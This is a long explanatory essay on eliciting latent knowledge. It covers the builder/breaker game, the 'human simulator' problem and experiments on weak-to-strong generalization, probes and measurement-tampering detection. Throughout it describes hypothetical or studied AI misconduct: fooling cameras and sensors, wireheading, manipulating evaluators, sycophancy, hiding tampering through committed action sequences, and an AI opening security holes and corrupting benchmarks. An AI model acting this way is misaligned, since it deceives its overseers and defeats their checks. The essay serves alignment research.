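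This time the breaker attacks the labels themselves. The search selects for good forecasts, and the model that forecasts best may have no variables for "diamond" or "robber". If those variables disappear, people have an excellent forecast of the video but can't tell whether the diamond is in the room. It might be worse if the variables stayed but came to mean something else, since people could go on labelling without noticing. Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things a model uses to describe the world.

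A mismatch could be as simple as an AI describing a room as atoms where people see solid objects. This example is easy to picture, but Christiano and colleagues think such a clean difference is unlikely in practice. An AI might also make long-term predictions from principles about memes and sociology that never refer to any individual's beliefs. They worry most about messy differences, where people wouldn't recognise the AI's internal structures as concepts at all. As evidence, they noted in 2021 that researchers could recognise some of the computation inside large language models but not much of the rest. They left open whether more capable models would be easier or harder to understand. The Alignment Research Center's contest rules nevertheless include arbitrarily severe mismatches in the hard case, because a worst-case standard requires it.

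The builder hasn't necessarily lost. Christiano and colleagues compare the builder's position to aliens giving us the code that simulates our universe, along with a program that renders the simulation as video. Humanity might have taken tens of thousands of years to discover that code. But once we had it, we could watch it run and look for the parts that correspond to familiar objects, and the right correspondence might seem obvious once somebody found it.

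To train a reporter this way, developers would have to explain how people could recognise the right correspondence in any model that gradient descent might produce. Christiano and colleagues have no such explanation. Without one, developers who simply search for a reporter that fits the available labels may again get a simulator, this time of people doing their best with whatever they can understand. Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding the correspondence "ontology identification", a term they took from earlier researchers. They focused on it, though they couldn't say whether it was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge.

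### Extrapolating to evaluators who don't exist

Each of these upgrades is limited by the best labeller the developers can find. Several contest entrants hoped to get past that limit by extrapolation. The Alignment Research Center writes H(1), H(2), H(3) and so on for increasingly careful evaluators, whose judgements eventually converge on the truth. Developers can get judgements from only the first *N* evaluators. They train a model on those judgements and hope that it continues the series to the truth.

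The model may instead learn H(*M*), an evaluator better than any in the training data but still fallible. Suppose the developers use five levels of evaluator and the model learns to answer as a level-eight evaluator would. If level eight would miss certain thefts, the model's answers will miss them too. If imitating level eight is also simpler and faster than direct translation, nothing in training favours the direct translator.

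A builder can block this by tagging every label with the level of the evaluator who gave it. Level eight doesn't make level two's mistakes, so a model that always answered like level eight would do badly on the labels tagged "two". Training then favours a model that takes a level as input and gives that level's answers, and the owner can ask it for level one million. But such a model has probably learned how the developers' data are generated, and that process could never produce an evaluator of level one million. The most likely explanation for the number might be an accident, such as a typing error, and an answer based on that explanation could be far from the truth.

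*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* implements something like the tagged version. The method attaches a description of the evaluator to each training example, then at deployment describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. In one experiment, the paper trains a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on political answers written from four slanted viewpoints, each tagged with its slant. When the model was asked for unbiased answers, an AI judge rated 64.8% of them even-handed, against 49.8% for a model trained on the same answers without tags. The original model scored 82.0%, so the tags undid a little under half of the drop.

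In the other experiment, a model had to say whether a user's one-digit addition was right. If the sum was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward of *s* for agreeing with the user. A tag indicated how suggestible the evaluator was. Training used values of *s* from 0.5 to 1.5, and at deployment the tag described an evaluator with no suggestibility. The model approved wrong sums 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% without tags, although in three of the nine training runs it still tended to agree with the user.

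The gains are encouraging but hardly test ARC's objection. Whenever *s* was below 1, correcting the user already scored higher than agreeing, so the model only had to extend a pattern already in its training. The researchers also knew what was wrong with their evaluators and could describe a better one. ARC's objection concerns a weakness that every evaluator in training shares and that perhaps nobody can describe.

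### Other uses of the same labels

Some entrants kept the labellers as they were and changed how training used their answers. One proposal hid random parts of the input to make it harder for a reporter to infer what people had concluded from the whole video. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a simulator that makes its best guess about the hidden parts. This is easier than it looks, because the training set includes only examples where people were confident about the answer.

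Another idea was to reward answers that help a person forecast the rest of the video. This favours the human simulator, which has already used the predictor's forecast of the whole video. It describes a world that works as people expect, so a person who believes the description will forecast well. Other entrants proposed training many reporters and keeping those that agree with the rest. That works only if some of them are already direct translators, and if training favours simulators, selecting for agreement will tend to favour them too.

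Training in simulated worlds escapes the argument, because developers can look up where the diamond is in a simulation without asking a person to judge. In 2022 ARC objected instead that building a wide range of sufficiently realistic simulations would be prohibitively difficult, and that a reporter that was honest in simulation might not stay honest in the real world.

### From labels to feedback in general

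The derivation still works if you replace answers with actions and labels with rewards. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), Abram Demski concludes more generally that when people teach an AI system through feedback, the feedback may fit the lesson they intend, but it will also fit "precisely modeling the feedback process". The human simulator is the version of this problem in which the feedback consists of labelled answers.

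Another instance is wireheading, where a system trained by reward takes control of the reward signal. A cleaning robot might earn a point whenever a sensor registers a clean floor. The points it has earned fit the goal of keeping the floor clean and the goal of keeping the sensor's reading clean equally well. The two goals call for different actions once the robot can cover the sensor. The danger is greater than with a reporter, because the robot can interfere with what judges it.

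In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system gets feedback only on the situation it is currently in, so nothing it experiences can contradict the hypothesis that only the number from the reward circuit matters. Demski credits Everitt and colleagues with a partial remedy, which is to let people give feedback on hypothetical situations as well. For example, they can give a low score to a situation in which the robot has covered its sensor. This deals with the simplest wireheader, but people still have to give the score, and the system might learn to manipulate them instead. The breaker can use the same counterexample that defeated the better-informed labellers, a system that models whoever gives the feedback.

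None of this is a forecast. Demski thinks readers of the alignment literature often mistake a breaker's statement for a confident prediction, and come away believing that researchers expect reinforcement learners to wirehead. The breaker claims only that reward signals can't rule out wireheading. In Demski's view, a safety plan that depended on agents wireheading would be about as doomed as one that depended on their never doing so.

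### What decides between the reporters

The same caution applies to the human simulator. When every label is correct, the two reporters have equal loss, so the derivation gives no reason to expect one over the other. When some labels are wrong, the human simulator has the lower loss, but training doesn't always find the model with the lowest loss. If 10 labels in 1,000 are false, a network might learn to answer truthfully because that is the simpler pattern, and never fit the false ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some, but not all, of its errors. Which reporter training produces depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to produce some models rather than others that fit the data equally well.

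A builder who doesn't want to rely on luck has to use something other than answers and labels, and Christiano and colleagues conclude that training probably needs information about what happens inside the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal computation directly, so the derivation doesn't apply to their methods. If one artificial neuron tracked the diamond, they could read that neuron after checking that it didn't track what people *believe* about the diamond. But if the link between the network's computation and the diamond is very complicated, they need a way to choose between rival interpretations, and under a complicated enough interpretation the network can appear to contain the structure they are looking for even when it doesn't.

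Christiano and colleagues next tried to shift the inductive bias towards the direct translator by penalising complexity or computation. A complexity penalty stops favouring the translator once the predictor is large enough. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, but that specification can grow with the predictor. In the Game of Life, the translator must store every cell of an object's pattern, so for large enough objects it becomes more complex than the simulator. A penalty on computation is more promising, because the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, whereas the simulator must do its own. It still fails if the training questions demand little human inference, since the simulator's work then stays roughly constant while the translator's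 may grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues found this objection less decisive than their others, and couldn't rule out a well-chosen set of hard questions that direct translation would answer with less computation than simulation.

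## Does a failure that is merely possible rule a family out?

Any method that trains only on people's answers could produce a human simulator, and under the Alignment Research Center's worst-case standard, that possibility is enough to reject all such methods. Alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks this standard rejects them too early. Which reporter a network learns depends on inductive bias, and he argues that researchers can investigate inductive bias by experiment before they abandon simple methods. He made this argument to Abram Demski in the comments under *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, and Demski defended the builder/breaker game. They argued mostly from theory, but researchers have since run relevant experiments.

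### Why reject a method that might work?

Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works on AI systems of human ability could fail soon afterwards. Experiments on earlier systems might give no clear sign of the coming failure until the danger was close, and fast AI progress would leave even less time to react. A long run of successes on weaker systems is therefore weak evidence that a method will keep working, because a method about to fail could have the same record.

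They also suspect that an algorithm that works in the worst case may be easier to design than one that works in practice, because they can quickly test ideas against small invented cases. Even a test case that defeated every algorithm they could think of would teach them something, because it would undermine their intuition that eliciting latent knowledge ought to be possible. They plan to run experiments later, once some method handles the simple cases.

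These are good reasons to look for a method with no known failures. They don't show that a method with a known possible failure would fail in practice, and a developer who had nothing better might still use it. Demski compares that developer to someone untrained in bridge design who has one day to deliver a blueprint. He thinks the best choice there is probably to deliver nothing, and he would say the same about building powerful AI without a well-argued plan, if holding back is an option.

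### Turner's objections

Turner complains that the game encourages researchers to "repeatedly condition on speculative dangers". Each time the breaker describes a failure, the builder treats it as real and moves to a more complicated scheme. After enough rounds, the builder is searching only a small set of convoluted solutions and may have discarded a simple method that would have worked.

His example is an agent that first learns by predicting and imitating data, and is then rewarded for approaching a diamond but not for approaching other objects. Two internal circuits could lead it to the reward. One responds to diamonds, while the other models the training process and steers the agent towards whatever produces reward. Turner conjectures that after the first stage, the agent has a usable concept of a diamond but no detailed model of its own training. The first rewards would then strengthen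 the diamond circuit. Once that circuit reliably earned the reward, further training would change little, so the other circuit would never develop.

Turner admits that this argument may fail, but asks what researchers should do about it. In his experience, breakers conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work, rather than asking which training settings would lead an agent to model the feedback process. Developers who had to choose a scheme tomorrow should add up the current probabilities, but researchers with more time can reduce the uncertainty. For example, they could use interpretability tools to find the concepts behind the decisions of an agent trained by imitation, then watch how reinforcement learning builds on those concepts.

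Turner also objects that the feedback-modelling argument would rule out too much. A breaker can always suppose that some part of the network models the training process, cares about getting a low loss, and gains influence because it succeeds. This supposition works against every loss function, even a hypothetical perfect one. Turner grants that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't make an argument less credible, but he doubts that Demski accepts the conclusion. He also thinks it is unfair to single out one motivation from the enormous range that the first few updates could strengthen. Early in training, the updates change the network, but it has no access to its loss function or its gradients.

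### Demski's replies

Demski answers that the builder can already make the moves Turner wants. He compares the game to searching a tree of options, where examining an option means arguing about it in more detail. A counterexample makes an option look less promising, but the searcher should return to it if the alternatives turn out worse. The builder can dispute a counterexample with the kind of argument Turner gives about the diamond. If the dispute depends on something testable, the builder can test it.

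The builder can also argue that failure is improbable rather than impossible. Demski imagines a builder who assumes that at least one of several coins will land heads, and a breaker who replies that they might all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of all tails is 1 in 1,024, which may still be too high if failure would be catastrophic, but with billions of coins it is negligible. The breaker's case can be stronger than any one counterexample suggests, because one improbable counterexample may be a sign of many more. To take an invented example, if a scheme faces 20 independent counterexamples, each with a 2% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

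Turner accepted much of this. He said he was criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, not the ideal version, and agreed that most of his point was that experiments can resolve some of the uncertainty. Demski admitted to a bias against such experiments, because he doesn't see how to apply results from today's systems to highly capable ones with much confidence. He compared this to working out what lies over the next hill by checking only this side of it.

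They still disagreed about large networks. Demski found Turner's conjecture reasonable for smaller ones, but a large enough network may contain, by chance, subnetworks that already implement the unwanted goal as well as the wanted one, and training then has to separate them. Turner expected training to favour subnetworks that don't model the training process, because they are simpler. Demski replied that a simplicity measure that reliably filtered out subnetworks that do model it would basically solve the problem of systems that hide their goals during training, but nobody has found one. The shortest program that fits a lot of data from our universe may well be a model of our universe, including the training process.

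On whether the argument condemns every loss function, Demski expects that developers will need losses that depend on what happens inside the network as well as on its outputs. A prior that favoured honest models could also work. His position is consistent, since any loss that depends only on outputs gives the same score to two networks with the same outputs. But that doesn't show how often training produces the bad network, and Turner is right that somebody has to check.

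### Do strong models copy a weaker supervisor?

To test this, researchers need a model that knows more than its labeller, on questions whose answers the researchers themselves can check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, created this situation at OpenAI by using a small language model as the labeller. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to get a ceiling. Their main measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

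gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The students almost always outperformed their supervisors. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. In reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This was the worst result of the three, on the task closest to how developers use human labels, since reward models help train chatbots.

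Burns and colleagues also checked directly whether students copied their supervisors' mistakes. A student that always answered correctly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. If the supervisor is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 80, the student must have copied at least 10 mistakes. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the incorrect labels. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

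Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, including those that contradicted the labels, also reduced copying. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little or did harm on some tasks, and when the student was only slightly larger than the supervisor.

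A builder has reason to be careful with the encouraging results. GPT-4's training probably never required it to model how a much smaller network makes mistakes, whereas future systems will probably have detailed models of people. Burns and colleagues list this difference among the weaknesses of their set-up, since it may make copying easier to avoid in their experiments than it will be later. Their students had also been trained on a lot of text by humans who could do these tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to draw out.

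Later work has tried to explain why students outperform their supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) builds on an inequality from earlier research:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit measures how far the student's predictions depart from the supervisor's labels, and ε is a correction term. If the supervisor's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.12 and ε is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that copies the labels perfectly has zero misfit, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that it will improve on the supervisor. The inequality can't be used to predict when a student will depart from the labels, and proofs of this kind often assume that the student can represent the correct answer.

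Other theorists have supplied conditions under which a student will improve on its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises these as giving the student more capacity, constraining its training more heavily, or stopping training before it absorbs the supervisor's errors. The paper also studies a simple regression problem in which the student has none of these advantages. This work gives the builder explicit assumptions to argue from, as Demski wanted. But several of these assumptions require training to fit the supervisor's labels less closely than it could, and Burns and colleagues expect that unlimited data and straightforward training would produce a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly.

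The kind of error also matters, because a student can more easily copy mistakes that follow a simple rule. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* gives sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as an example of such a rule. In the paper's arithmetic experiment, the model approved wrong sums about as often before training on the flawed rewards (47.4%) as after it, so the rewards preserved a habit it already had.

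### Does a model that gives the wrong answer still track the truth?

A model trained to copy wrong labels may still represent the right answers internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give false answers, then looked for the correct ones inside them. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". For addition, the faulty rule counted a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

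They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations. Their main probes learned from correctly labelled Alice questions, so they are in effect very small reporters, trained by the method that the human simulator is supposed to defeat. The truth and the model's own answer coincide in Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn to detect either. Only Bob's prompts show which one it learned.

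In the middle layers of the networks, the probes mostly tracked the truth. Their score was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it still recovered 75% on average. On the datasets where the gap was wide enough to measure reliably, the share ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on sentiment. An unsupervised method that looks for consistent answers recovered only 15% when trained on the unlabelled mixture of prompts it was designed for.

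This is some evidence for Turner's view, because the labels were consistent with both the truth and what a labeller would believe, and the probes usually tracked the truth. But a linear probe can only read what the network already represents, and is too simple to compute what a labeller would believe. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether the truth is easy to find in these networks than of whether a powerful reporter would report it.

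Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research came closer to the SmartVault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They generated short Python programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". In some programs the diamond is gone but all three measurements are positive. For example, the code may leave an equally hard rock behind and rewrite the functions that report shine and contents.

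The researchers trained a small model to predict the measurements. The model then had to distinguish real diamonds from faked readings, without true labels for any program complicated enough to contain tampering. Four techniques did much better than simple baselines. One was to train a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed, a sign of failed tampering, in the hope that it would also detect successful tampering.

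The same techniques did less well on three other datasets. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI with a profit target that sometimes deceives its auditors. Probes trained only on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate the fraudulent successes above the real ones. In another, no technique came close to distinguishing correct programs from wrong ones that passed all their tests. The trusted examples were accurate in every dataset, but what the models learned from them didn't always generalize.

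Later researchers have kept the trusted set and looked for inputs on which a model behaves differently than it does on that set. Mallen and colleagues tried this on their quirky models and separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detector was partly just responding to a new name. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested detectors on names that hadn't appeared in the trusted set. On all but one dataset, detection didn't improve, and it often got much worse.

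Results also varied between models. The best detector that could study unlabelled test examples averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, and many scores for Llama on non-arithmetic tasks were near chance. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful when little is at stake. Work on them continues in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which proposes comparing a new input with trusted ones by measuring how much the model's outputs on both depend on the same parameters.

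Johnston and colleagues also found that their models often learned to answer correctly before they learned to answer differently for Bob. On a few datasets, the models never properly learned the difference. Burns and colleagues saw a similar order, with accuracy rising before it fell. In both cases the truth seems to have been easier to learn than somebody's mistakes, though the models had learned a lot of correct information before the experiments began.

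### Easy questions, hard questions and a professor's opinion

One approach is to train on easy questions that people can label reliably and hope the model generalises to the rest, as in ARC's first proposal. Another is to train without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) does this by fine-tuning a model on labels it generates itself. An algorithm searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another.

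On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, this method did as well as training on correct labels. On Alpaca, which contains chatbot instructions, it beat training on labels from crowdworkers. The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without any human labels. It performed about as well overall as a version trained on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Models evidently contain knowledge that ordinary human labelling fails to bring out.

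But these tests may be too easy. If truth is the most noticeable difference between the answers in a dataset, almost any method that looks for a consistent pattern will find it. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets where something else stands out more. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a line to the prompt saying that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random. Most methods, including probes trained on easy questions, lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

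In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were correct. With the exception of one kind of ensemble, they followed the statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy, even though the prompt asked about accuracy. The professor experiment is the closest of these to the human simulator, because the competing signal is what somebody believes. An earlier theorem showed that the objective of unsupervised probes doesn't single out truth.

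Easy-to-hard training sometimes worked well. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to detect malicious sequences of computer commands. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, well ahead of methods trained on commands that were almost all harmless, but only 0.67 on the 8B model. Combining easy labels with unsupervised training helped in some cases but didn't remove the problems.

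Methods also tended to be about as confident on political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on maths. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or the methods for learning from weak supervisors, so their results don't cover the whole family. But they point out that developers would most want to use any method in the family where no correct labels are available to them, and that a failure there could go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

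### Can developers train for honesty directly?

Some researchers train models on examples of honesty. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests this on Qwen models, which come from a Chinese developer and, because of censorship, withhold information they have. In some training examples, an assistant answers dishonestly and then admits it when the user asks. Training on Alpaca's ordinary chatbot data, included as a control, also raised honesty scores.

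When they had DeepSeek-V3.2, another Chinese model, rewrite the Alpaca answers, most of that gain disappeared. They suggest that the original data may have led the models to adopt non-Chinese values. If so, the control models may have learned to answer like a different set of people, who happened to be right on the test questions, without becoming more likely to report what they know. A breaker would predict this confusion, because a simulator of well-informed people gives the same answers to such questions as an honest model.

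Developers can also intervene on the network directly. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) adjusted models' activations as the models answered, varying the strength smoothly from layer to layer. They used a benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge, so models don't lose marks for honest mistakes. Six of seven models were more honest with this method than with no steering or single-layer steering. The method required no further training, which suggests that the models could already have given more honest answers.

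However, Canavan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary human feedback made language models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. A breaker would expect an effect in this direction when the reward depends on what evaluators believe.

### Three verdicts

People who say that a counterexample "rules out" a family might mean that the family lacks a guarantee, that it is likely to fail, or that researchers have seen it fail. The evidence on training with human labels supports the first claim.

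A human simulator fits the labels at least as well as a direct translator does, so the labels can't guarantee that training finds the translator. This follows from the argument alone, and no number of successful experiments would change it.

Researchers have seen particular methods fail, but not the whole family. Strong students copied some of their supervisors' errors, and probes trained on trusted stories rated the fraudulent ones higher. But other methods that used only labels did well, and most of the failures were partial. A full human simulator is a model that knows the truth in general but reliably reports the labellers' view instead, and none of these experiments produced one through ordinary training. The quirky models come closest, but researchers trained them to behave that way.

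It is still unclear whether the family is likely to fail. Larger students copied fewer errors, and several models learned the truth before they learned the mistakes, so it would be wrong to treat the human simulator as the expected result. But most of these experiments used small models and simple tasks, and the students were copying other networks or artificial rules. ARC worries about a system that understands people well and acts in ways they can't check. Estimating the likelihood of failure in that case would need an argument that today's inductive biases persist in much more capable systems, and neither Turner nor Demski claimed to have such an argument.

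## How do researchers draw a general lesson from one broken proposal?

When a breaker defeats a proposal, researchers know for certain only that this one proposal can fail. To learn about others, they have to work out which feature of the proposal the breaker's argument relied on, and which other proposals share it. Several researchers have written about how they do this, and the 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) nearly two hundred proposals to practise on.

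### Find the hope behind the design

The breaker usually attacks a whole category of proposals first, which is easier once someone has stated the category's central hope in a sentence. In a post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano restated the ideas of four researchers and reduced them to "two fundamental hopes".

One idea was that some extra sensor or experiment would expose any tampering. The tiny machines that imitate everything in the room were part of his answer to it. The other idea was that hidden tampering resembles visible tampering. An AI that feeds the camera a false picture of a safe diamond could, with slightly different actions, feed it a picture of something physically impossible. People would recognise the impossible picture as tampering, so they could reject any plan that closely resembled the plan that produced it.

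Without asking how anyone would measure the resemblance, Christiano described an AI that begins by committing itself to a hash of its next 50,000 actions, a short code that changes if any of the actions changes. The AI then installs a device that cuts power to its motors unless its actions match the code. Changing action 34,279 might otherwise have made the tampering visible, but now it stops the AI and no tampering happens, so people can't find a similar plan with visible tampering. In a more realistic version, the surroundings are so chaotic that a different action at step 17 changes what the AI can do at step 140. Hidden and visible tampering then need different preparations from the start, and people who compare the two lists of actions may see nothing in common.

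Demski gives a reason for aiming at the hope behind a proposal in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, where he asks for counterexamples that "rule out as many similar proposals as possible". He also treats the kind of objection a plan attracts as evidence about the plan. A breaker who thinks a plan is hopeless should try to show it without waiting for the details. If the breaker's best objection to a rough sketch is a fiddly technical one, the breaker probably finds the sketch plausible, and the builder should make it more precise. A breaker who feels that a whole plan is doomed but finds only small faults in it can still eliminate the builder's versions one at a time, though slowly.

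In its contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) similarly accepted a vague idea if it came with a new counterexample that ruled out a whole category of proposals. Entrants without a counterexample had to describe their proposal precisely enough for ARC to see how to implement it.

### Christiano's three examples

In 2021, before the ELK report, Christiano described how he played both sides of the game by himself. He gave three examples, each starting from an attempt to repair the previous one.

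The first proposal was plain human feedback, which works like the SmartVault and fails in the same way, when the search finds a plan that fools the cameras. To test such a failure story, Christiano adds details and checks whether it still makes sense. The AI might set configuration files to open security holes nobody understands, then send an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. Or, when asked to design a computing cluster, it might corrupt the benchmarks developers use to compare designs. Adding details tends to expose an incoherent story, but this one still made sense. He therefore ruled out human feedback as a worst-case solution, though he thought the failure was far from certain in practice.

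The second proposal gave the human judges AI assistants. It covers a family of methods, including debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI helpers to evaluate other AIs' work. A breaker could look for a separate fault in each method. For example, a debater might confuse the judge, or a small error might grow as it passed along a chain of helpers. But builders can try to repair faults like these without abandoning the method.

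Christiano and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the builder has solved every other difficulty. For example, they assume that the assistants work as well as anyone could hope. This leaves the premise that the methods share, which is roughly that assistants can break a hard question into pieces small enough for people to check.

The drawback of this concession is that it sets aside the ordinary faults that developers may meet first. An objection that applies equally to debate and amplification would do little to help a company choose between them for next year's model.

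### Inaccessible information

Christiano (2020) had already attacked this premise in *Inaccessible Information*. He calls information accessible if people can check it themselves, or if the simplest model that gives the checkable answers also gives that information. He calls all other information inaccessible.

A model that predicts what Alice will say next may do so partly by representing what she is thinking. People can check its predictions against what she says, but they can't check its representation against her thoughts. Learning to predict her words probably won't also make the model describe her thoughts, because somebody would have to specify extra machinery to put them into words. Christiano lists many similar pairs. For example, people can check what a financial statement shows but perhaps not how much money they really have, and they can tell whether an argument is convincing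 more easily than whether it is correct.

He worries most about knowledge that resembles intuition. Someone who senses that one tower of cards is steadier than another may be able to say only that the feeling comes from long experience and has usually been right, which leaves no steps for anyone to check.

He builds on this point to give a failure story for the whole family of assistant methods. Training searches through many possible models of the world and keeps one that predicts videos well. This model also predicts events off screen, such as which program a computer is running. The search takes far more computation than the finished AI can do when answering a question, and it produces too many intermediate results for the AI to store. An assistant therefore can't retrace the search or divide it into pieces for a person to check.

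People can then trust the model anyway and risk approving a plan in which off-screen computers later corrupt the cameras, or refuse to use it and fall behind competitors who do. To show how badly those who refuse might fall behind, Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves some easily checked number. Its code would become unmaintainable and it would use up its customers' goodwill, because the numbers don't measure maintainability or goodwill.

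### A failure story that failed

The third proposal was imitative generalisation, in which people adopt the best model of the world that a search can find, instead of asking assistants to explain it. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* describes its purpose as letting an overseer learn or access everything the AI knows. Christiano treated it as a family of proposals, since developers could choose the space of models, the search method and the measure of plausibility in many ways.

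In his first story of how it fails, the AI models the world as atoms and simulates them. It can predict the video directly from the simulation, so it never needs a concept of a diamond. The search favors models that predict well and are plausible beforehand, and every extra fact in a model makes it less plausible.

Suppose the atomic model takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a dictionary that picks out diamonds takes 50 more. If each extra bit halves a model's prior plausibility, adding the dictionary makes the model 2⁵⁰ times less plausible, a factor of about a quadrillion. The dictionary doesn't improve the forecasts, because the atoms already determine the video. So the search leaves the dictionary out, and people get excellent forecasts with no way to ask about the diamond.

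Christiano then examined his own story and found it inconsistent, which meant the builder had won that round. The computer that runs the simulation is part of the world it has to simulate, and no computer can run a detailed simulation of physics that includes itself.

He repaired the story by dropping the assumption that the AI tracks every atom. An AI that can't do this has to reason about some things in a rougher, higher-level way, but it needn't use human concepts. Its concepts might be lower-level than ours, or simpler and alien, and people would again have good forecasts that don't explicitly represent a diamond. After more thought, he concluded that this version could probably happen. The ontology mismatch described in the ELK report is the same difficulty.

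Researchers can test how widely an objection applies by changing the details of the scheme it targets. Christiano's correction tested the general lesson by changing the details of the counterexample instead. The argument still worked without the atoms, because it needed only a model that forecasts well without human concepts.

The repaired story is weaker in one respect. Human concepts can't improve on a perfect atomic simulation, but they might improve a rougher model's predictions, and even a small improvement could justify including a concept such as "robber". In the invented example, improving the forecast by 0.00005 bits per frame over a million frames of video would offset the dictionary's 50 bits. The breaker now has to assume that the alien concepts already do everything the human ones could.

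Christiano would still have learned something general if he hadn't been able to repair the story. When a story contradicts a fact about the world, he may add that fact to the assumptions a builder can rely on and discard every other story that violates it. When he has many failure stories and no new algorithm, he tries to combine them into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible, which he would also count as success. He compares this to the early days of cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually developed exact definitions of security.

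### Claim that nothing else can work, then argue back

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, urges people to draw very wide conclusions from each failure. He suggests claiming that "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X" and then arguing against that claim. He calls this an inverse of the builder/breaker game. The claim is that a whole class of proposals fails, and an opponent refutes it by describing a proposal in that class that would work.

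Benson-Tilsen admits that such sweeping claims are much more likely to be wrong than narrow ones, but he thinks a doubtful hypothesis is better than none. He also advises beginners to break about five proposals, invent one or two, then break those and some from the literature. He recommends working mostly on full proposals because he thinks people who work only on components don't learn to spot shell games, in which the hard part of the problem keeps moving out of sight. His only evidence for any of this is the roughly ten years he has spent on the problem.

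One of his examples is a researcher who studies neurons for a while and decides that this is too indirect a way to understand a mind. The researcher should then consider whether *every* indirect way of understanding a mind has serious drawbacks, and whether interpretability research on neural networks has them too.

An opponent can reasonably reply that artificial networks are easier to study than brains. Brain scientists can record only a small fraction of a person's neurons, and they can't replay a thought with one neuron changed. Developers can read every activation in a network, alter one, and run the same input again. The lesson extends to networks if the researcher's trouble with brains came from not knowing what to look for in a mind, but not if it came from poor measurements. The researcher may not have known which of these the lesson depended on until someone objected.

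Christiano similarly recommends that researchers "write out the proof that there is no solution" and look for a fatal hole. He listed several possible holes in his own argument about inaccessible information. One is that an honest model might need less computation, because a model that says whatever will please its trainers has to work out the truth and then also decide what to say. Another is that developers might use the model from one stage of training to check the model at the next. The ELK report later examined penalties on computation, and contest entrants proposed training reporters in stages.

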